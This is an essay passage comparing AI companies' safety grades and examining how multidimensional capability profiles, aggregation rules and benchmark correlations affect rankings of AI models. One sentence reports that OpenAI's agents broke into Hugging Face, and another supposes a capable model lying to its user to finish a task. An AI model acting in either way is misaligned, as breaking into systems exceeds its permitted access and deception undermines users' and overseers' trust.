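| Risk assessment | F | D- |
| Current harms | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D |
| Overall | D- (0.87) | F (0.65) |

Alibaba's models did better than reviewers expected on safety benchmarks, but the company has not published a safety framework. xAI has a framework, though reviewers found its thresholds effectively non-binding. xAI also failed on current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual abuse images. A business choosing a chatbot for the public would have good reason to prefer Alibaba, while someone interested only in risk assessment and safety frameworks would rank xAI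 higher.

The letters also exaggerate some differences and hide others. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the table of results and as a C+ in the text. On the numerical scale behind the letters, the step from F to D- is 0.7, while every other step is 0.3 or 0.4, so a single F lowers the average a lot. Alibaba's letter grades match or beat those of the Chinese company Z.ai in every domain, yet Z.ai ranks one place higher with 0.88, because the letters hide differences in the scores.

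Still, the overall ranking is less arbitrary than these cases suggest. In 31 of the 36 pairs of companies, one company's grades are at least as high as the other's in every domain. Anthropic's grades are at least as high as everyone else's in all six domains, and no reasonable set of weights would put Mistral, which came last, above Anthropic.

The choice of rule matters more for what the grade means. Averaging lets good information sharing make up for poor preparation for existential risks (here, catastrophes from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). If the lowest domain set the grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. That would be a better warning to anyone who thinks a company is unsafe without a credible plan for controlling such AI, whatever else it does. But Meta and Mistral would both get an F, even though Meta has a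 C- for its safety framework and Mistral has an F.

No aggregation rule can make up for limited evidence. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies publish, and acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. Neither Alibaba nor xAI answered its survey, so some of their low grades may reflect undisclosed information more than poor practice. The evidence also ends on June 3, 2026, several weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

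## Capability profiles and whether the dimensions are independent

The AI Safety Index can rank most pairs of companies without weighting its six domains, because a company with a better grade in one domain usually has grades at least as good in the others. If an AI model that is better at one task is also usually at least as good at others, a single level hides little. Several groups have published profiles of what general AI models can do, and others have tested how closely these abilities rise together.

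### Performance and generality

Most of these profiles are meant to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people can. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it covers.

| Level | Performance | Narrow system | General system |
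|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Crowd workers hired online |
| 1: Emerging | At least as good as an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | Top 1% | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

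Neither AlphaGo nor ChatGPT ranks above the other on this grid, because AlphaGo performs better but ChatGPT handles a wider range of tasks. Lassiter and Bent note that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found the split between narrow and general systems too crude and gave generality its own scale in their profile of agents.

A general system's level is the performance it reaches on "most" tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, so it was Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues did not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expected it to be very high. Suppose a model's levels on ten tasks are 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The model is Expert (level 3) if "most" means six tasks, Competent (level 2) if it means eight, and Emerging (level 1) if it means nine.

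Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from performance, and they don't assume that a higher performance level is more dangerous in every way. An Expert general system could put many people out of work, but it would probably make fewer mistakes than a Competent one. They also warn that a system could be dangerous if it becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning.

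### Nine scales for the state of the art

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published nine scales in 2025 to help policymakers compare AI with people. Two cover communication (language and social interaction), four cover thinking (problem-solving, creativity, critical reflection on one's own thinking, and learning and memory), and three cover perception and movement (vision, handling objects and robotics). Each scale runs from 1, for problems AI has already solved, to 5, for everything people can do in that area. AI's ratings all fell between levels 2 and 3, but they describe the AI of November 2024 and are now badly out of date.

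OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that each scale generally combines several dimensions, and that experts used judgement where no good test existed. The ratings also describe the state of the art, not any particular system. If one program is excellent at vision and another at language, both ratings go up, even if no program is good at both. The nine ratings therefore profile the field and can't show whether one model dominates another.

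The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for AGI, so a system's lowest rating determines whether it qualifies. In 2026, the OECD combined the scales differently, comparing AI's ratings with each occupation's requirements to produce an "AI Capability Gap" index. A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities the job needs. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives a gap of 2.6 for sales jobs and 5.8 for both legal and teaching jobs. The shared total doesn't show whether AI lacks the same abilities for legal work as for teaching, which someone planning training for lawyers or teachers would need to know.

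### Ten domains and one total

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of research on how test scores correlate. Each domain contributes up to 10 points to an AGI score out of 100.

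| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 rates at least as high as GPT-4 on every dimension, but how large the improvement appears depends on whether we add the ratings or take the lowest one. The sum more than doubled, while the lowest rating stayed at zero because neither model could store new long-term memories. A future model could reach a sum of 90 and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next.

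The cap of 10 points also means that a model far better at mathematics than any educated adult gets no more credit for it than GPT-5 did. That is reasonable in a definition of human-level AI, but it makes the total a poor guide to danger, since the abilities that worry safety teams may be the ones where a model greatly exceeds most people.

The choice of profile can also decide whether a model counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current models are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition considered, the claim held only under those based on task performance. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring, so other people might reach different verdicts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing efforts miss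 parts of human cognition, and proposes another taxonomy.

### Rating the questions as well as the model

A score of 80% on a test means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes, which also affect its difficulty. The resulting set, called ADeLe, has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated the questions using written rubrics, and on a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

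To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions on which no other demand is higher and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the questions selected for natural science correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. If the test had repeated the hardest questions hundreds of times, the model's accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its estimated ability would have stayed at 4.3.

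ADeLe has no overall score. In an example from the paper, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. Comparing only the averages would suggest that it should succeed, since its average ability (2.25) is above the average demand (1.25).

### How often two models can be ranked

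If d dimensions are independent, the chance that one of two random systems dominates the other is 2^(1 − d). Correlation raises this chance, and an exact formula exists for two normally distributed dimensions.

Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between two random systems on the two dimensions. One system dominates if D₁ and D₂ have the same sign. If the dimensions have correlation r, so do the differences, and after rescaling they can be written as:

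D₁ = U

D₂ = rU + √(1 − r²) V

Here U and V are independent standard normal variables, so the point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The lines D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0 cross at the origin, and the signs differ in two opposite wedges between them, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together the wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the full circle, so:

Chance that one system dominates = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

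With d dimensions, if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that one system dominates the other is 2/(d + 1). Each difference between the systems is then the sum of a shared part S and a separate part with the same distribution. The first system dominates if every separate part is greater than −S, which makes −S the smallest of d + 1 independent draws. This has probability 1/(d + 1), and the second system is equally likely to dominate.

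| Correlation | Two dimensions | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 86% | About 61% |
| 0.99 | 95% | About 88% |

Even when scores on different dimensions have a correlation of 0.9, about one pair of systems in seven has no clear winner on two dimensions, because each system scores higher on one of them. With ten dimensions, more than a third of pairs have no system that scores higher on all ten. These are mostly pairs with similar overall ability. A single level is therefore a good way to tell an old, weak model from a new, strong one, but it is much less reliable for comparing two leading models released in the same month, which is the comparison a customer usually faces.

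### What benchmark scores have in common

Early studies disagreed about whether language models had one general ability. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found that one factor explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, one factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation.

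Some later results are even more favourable to a single number. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. For 19 models and five benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, one component explained 90% of the variation, partly because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the component still explained 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71. By the formula above, two benchmarks with that correlation would agree on the order of about 75% of pairs of models.

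The correlations were weaker among the newest models. The table covers four of the benchmarks, with the models grouped by release date.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variation explained by one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall to models trained to reason at length before answering, but four models are far too few to establish the link. When he pooled the models from all periods, one component still explained 93% of the variance.

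The correlation can be high across the pool and low among the newest models because it depends on how varied the sample is. Suppose each of two abilities is the sum of a model's general strength and a separate, independent part with a variance of 1. In a sample that runs from very weak to very strong models, general strength might have a variance of 9, which makes the correlation 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among leading models of similar strength, that variance might be only 1, which makes the correlation 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the abilities are normally distributed, the chance that both rank two randomly chosen models in the same order drops from 86% to 67%, even though each ability depends on general strength in the same way in both samples.

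Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the general component and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. This average is weak evidence of real trade-offs, because when five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general component, their remainders nearly cancel out, which forces an average correlation of about −1/4. The individual correlations are more informative. Advanced mathematics and graduate-level science still rose together (0.59), while graduate-level science and simple word problems moved in opposite directions (−0.80).

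Epoch AI, a research group, treats general ability as one quantity in its Capabilities Index, which it launched in 2025. The index combines dozens of benchmarks by estimating one ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so Epoch can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Later that year, Epoch also found a second dimension, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, including Anthropic's Claude models, are relatively good at working as agents and relatively poor at vision and mathematics. The index is useful for following overall progress, but someone choosing a model to read X-rays would also want to know its score on the second dimension.

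In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues used ADeLe's approach to profile six models from Google and OpenAI on eight dimensions. The profiles had a "remarkably similar" shape, high on knowledge, language and social understanding and low on reasoning about objects. This similarity is weaker evidence for a single level than it seems, because the rubrics for different dimensions aren't equally strict. A strict rubric lowers every model's rating on that dimension, so all the profiles dip in the same place.

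Comparing models on the same dimension avoids this problem, and the gaps between them varied by dimension. The models differed relatively little in knowledge and language, but in planning and simulating actions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best model 2.37, a gap of nearly two levels of task difficulty. Describing these models as differing only in overall level would leave out where the best ones had improved.

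### From many models to one

Even a strong correlation between abilities across models may not hold when developers change their training methods. Krakauer points out that models, unlike people who take intelligence tests, aren't independent members of a natural population. Developers train them on overlapping data, build each one to improve on the last and aim for good scores on well-known benchmarks. These practices can make largely unrelated abilities rise together.

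The ADeLe profiles show how a new training method can separate abilities. Among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on size. Training a model to reason step by step raised its logical and quantitative reasoning, even in small models trained on the answers of larger ones. A small reasoning model may therefore be better at logic than a large model without that training, but know less. In a sample from before reasoning models existed, size would have raised both abilities, and nobody could have predicted from their correlation that a new training method would separate them.

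A correlation across models also doesn't show what happens when someone changes one of them. People who are good at mathematics tend to have large vocabularies, but an algebra course teaches few new words. Similarly, a developer can remove material about viruses from a model's training data without making the model worse at coding. The average relationship between biology and coding scores across a hundred other models would then give the wrong prediction for that model. It would also have been wrong for GPT-6 Astra, which was far better than its predecessor at cyberattacks but no better on a test of pathogen knowledge.

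### Whether safety rises with capability

These figures all measure abilities. A safety level also depends on properties such as honesty and resistance to misuse, which could rise, fall or stay the same as ability increases.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) calculated a general capability score for dozens of language models and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks mostly tracked capability, with correlations of about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Bias and resistance to jailbreaks correlated much more weakly with capability. More capable models did worse on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, where a safe model is one that can't answer the questions.

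The paper's title refers to passing off ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. A developer could improve its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model. Avoiding a misconception requires factual knowledge, so the high correlation doesn't prove that capable models are more honest. A model could answer every question correctly and still lie to its user when lying helped it finish a task. Anyone using such a correlation to justify a single safety level should first check that the benchmark measures the safety property and not knowledge of the right answer.

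No one seems to have repeated this analysis on the leading models of 2026. Recent work has focused on the quality of the benchmarks. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those have a principled basis for where the lines are drawn. A model that gives mild insults and one that gives working instructions for a weapon could therefore get the same score if they fail equally often.

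Yu and colleagues also observe that GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2 but may be less safe, because GPT-2 could not give useful help with weapons. Refusals can offset the added danger, so the overall effect of capability on safety depends on the safeguards. This is a reason to rate capability and safety separately, however strongly they correlate in past models.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities alongside abilities. Propensities are harder to rank, since for many of them the best value is somewhere in the middle. For example, a higher rating for "asks for permission" is better only up to a point, because an agent that never asks its user a question will make avoidable mistakes, but one that asks before every step is useless. The idea of one profile dominating another therefore needs care when the profiles include propensities.

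### Forecasting success on new tasks

A profile is useful in practice if it predicts something that one number can't. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of their 15 models to predict which questions the model would get right, using the questions' demand ratings and how hard the answers were to guess. They compared these programs with two that worked from the text of the question. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are averages that give more weight to stronger models.

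| Prediction from | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The text, using a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| The text, using simple word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On entirely new benchmarks, the score for predictions from demand ratings fell to 0.75, while both text-based methods dropped much further. Once the questions had ratings, training a predictor on them took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned language model.

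The large gain over average accuracy was guaranteed, because average accuracy gives every question the same chance of success and so can't score above 0.5. A fairer baseline would combine one ability score for the model with one difficulty rating for each question, as Epoch's index does for whole benchmarks. Without one, the main comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from having many dimensions and how much comes from accounting for question difficulty at all. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the dimensions predicted almost as well as the full set, which suggests that many of the others add little.

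The experiment also supports profiles of questions more directly than profiles of models. Each program learned how one model responded to different demands, and never used the model's 18 ability scores. The programs could have worked just as well if all 15 models had shared the same strengths and weaknesses. A manager deciding which tasks to give to AI could benefit from such predictions even if a single score were enough to choose the model.

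Prunty and colleagues use models' ability profiles to judge which work suits them. They asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their main activities, then combined each model's abilities into a weighted average for each activity. A setting in their formula controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness, and they chose a value between full compensation and a score set by the weakest ability alone.

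In a simulation of 20 invented models whose true abilities were known, the method's suitability ranking had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the correct one. But the simulated models followed the same assumptions that the method uses to estimate abilities. Prunty and colleagues have not yet tested whether the scores predict how well AI does real work, and they recommend a pilot before anyone relies on the scores.
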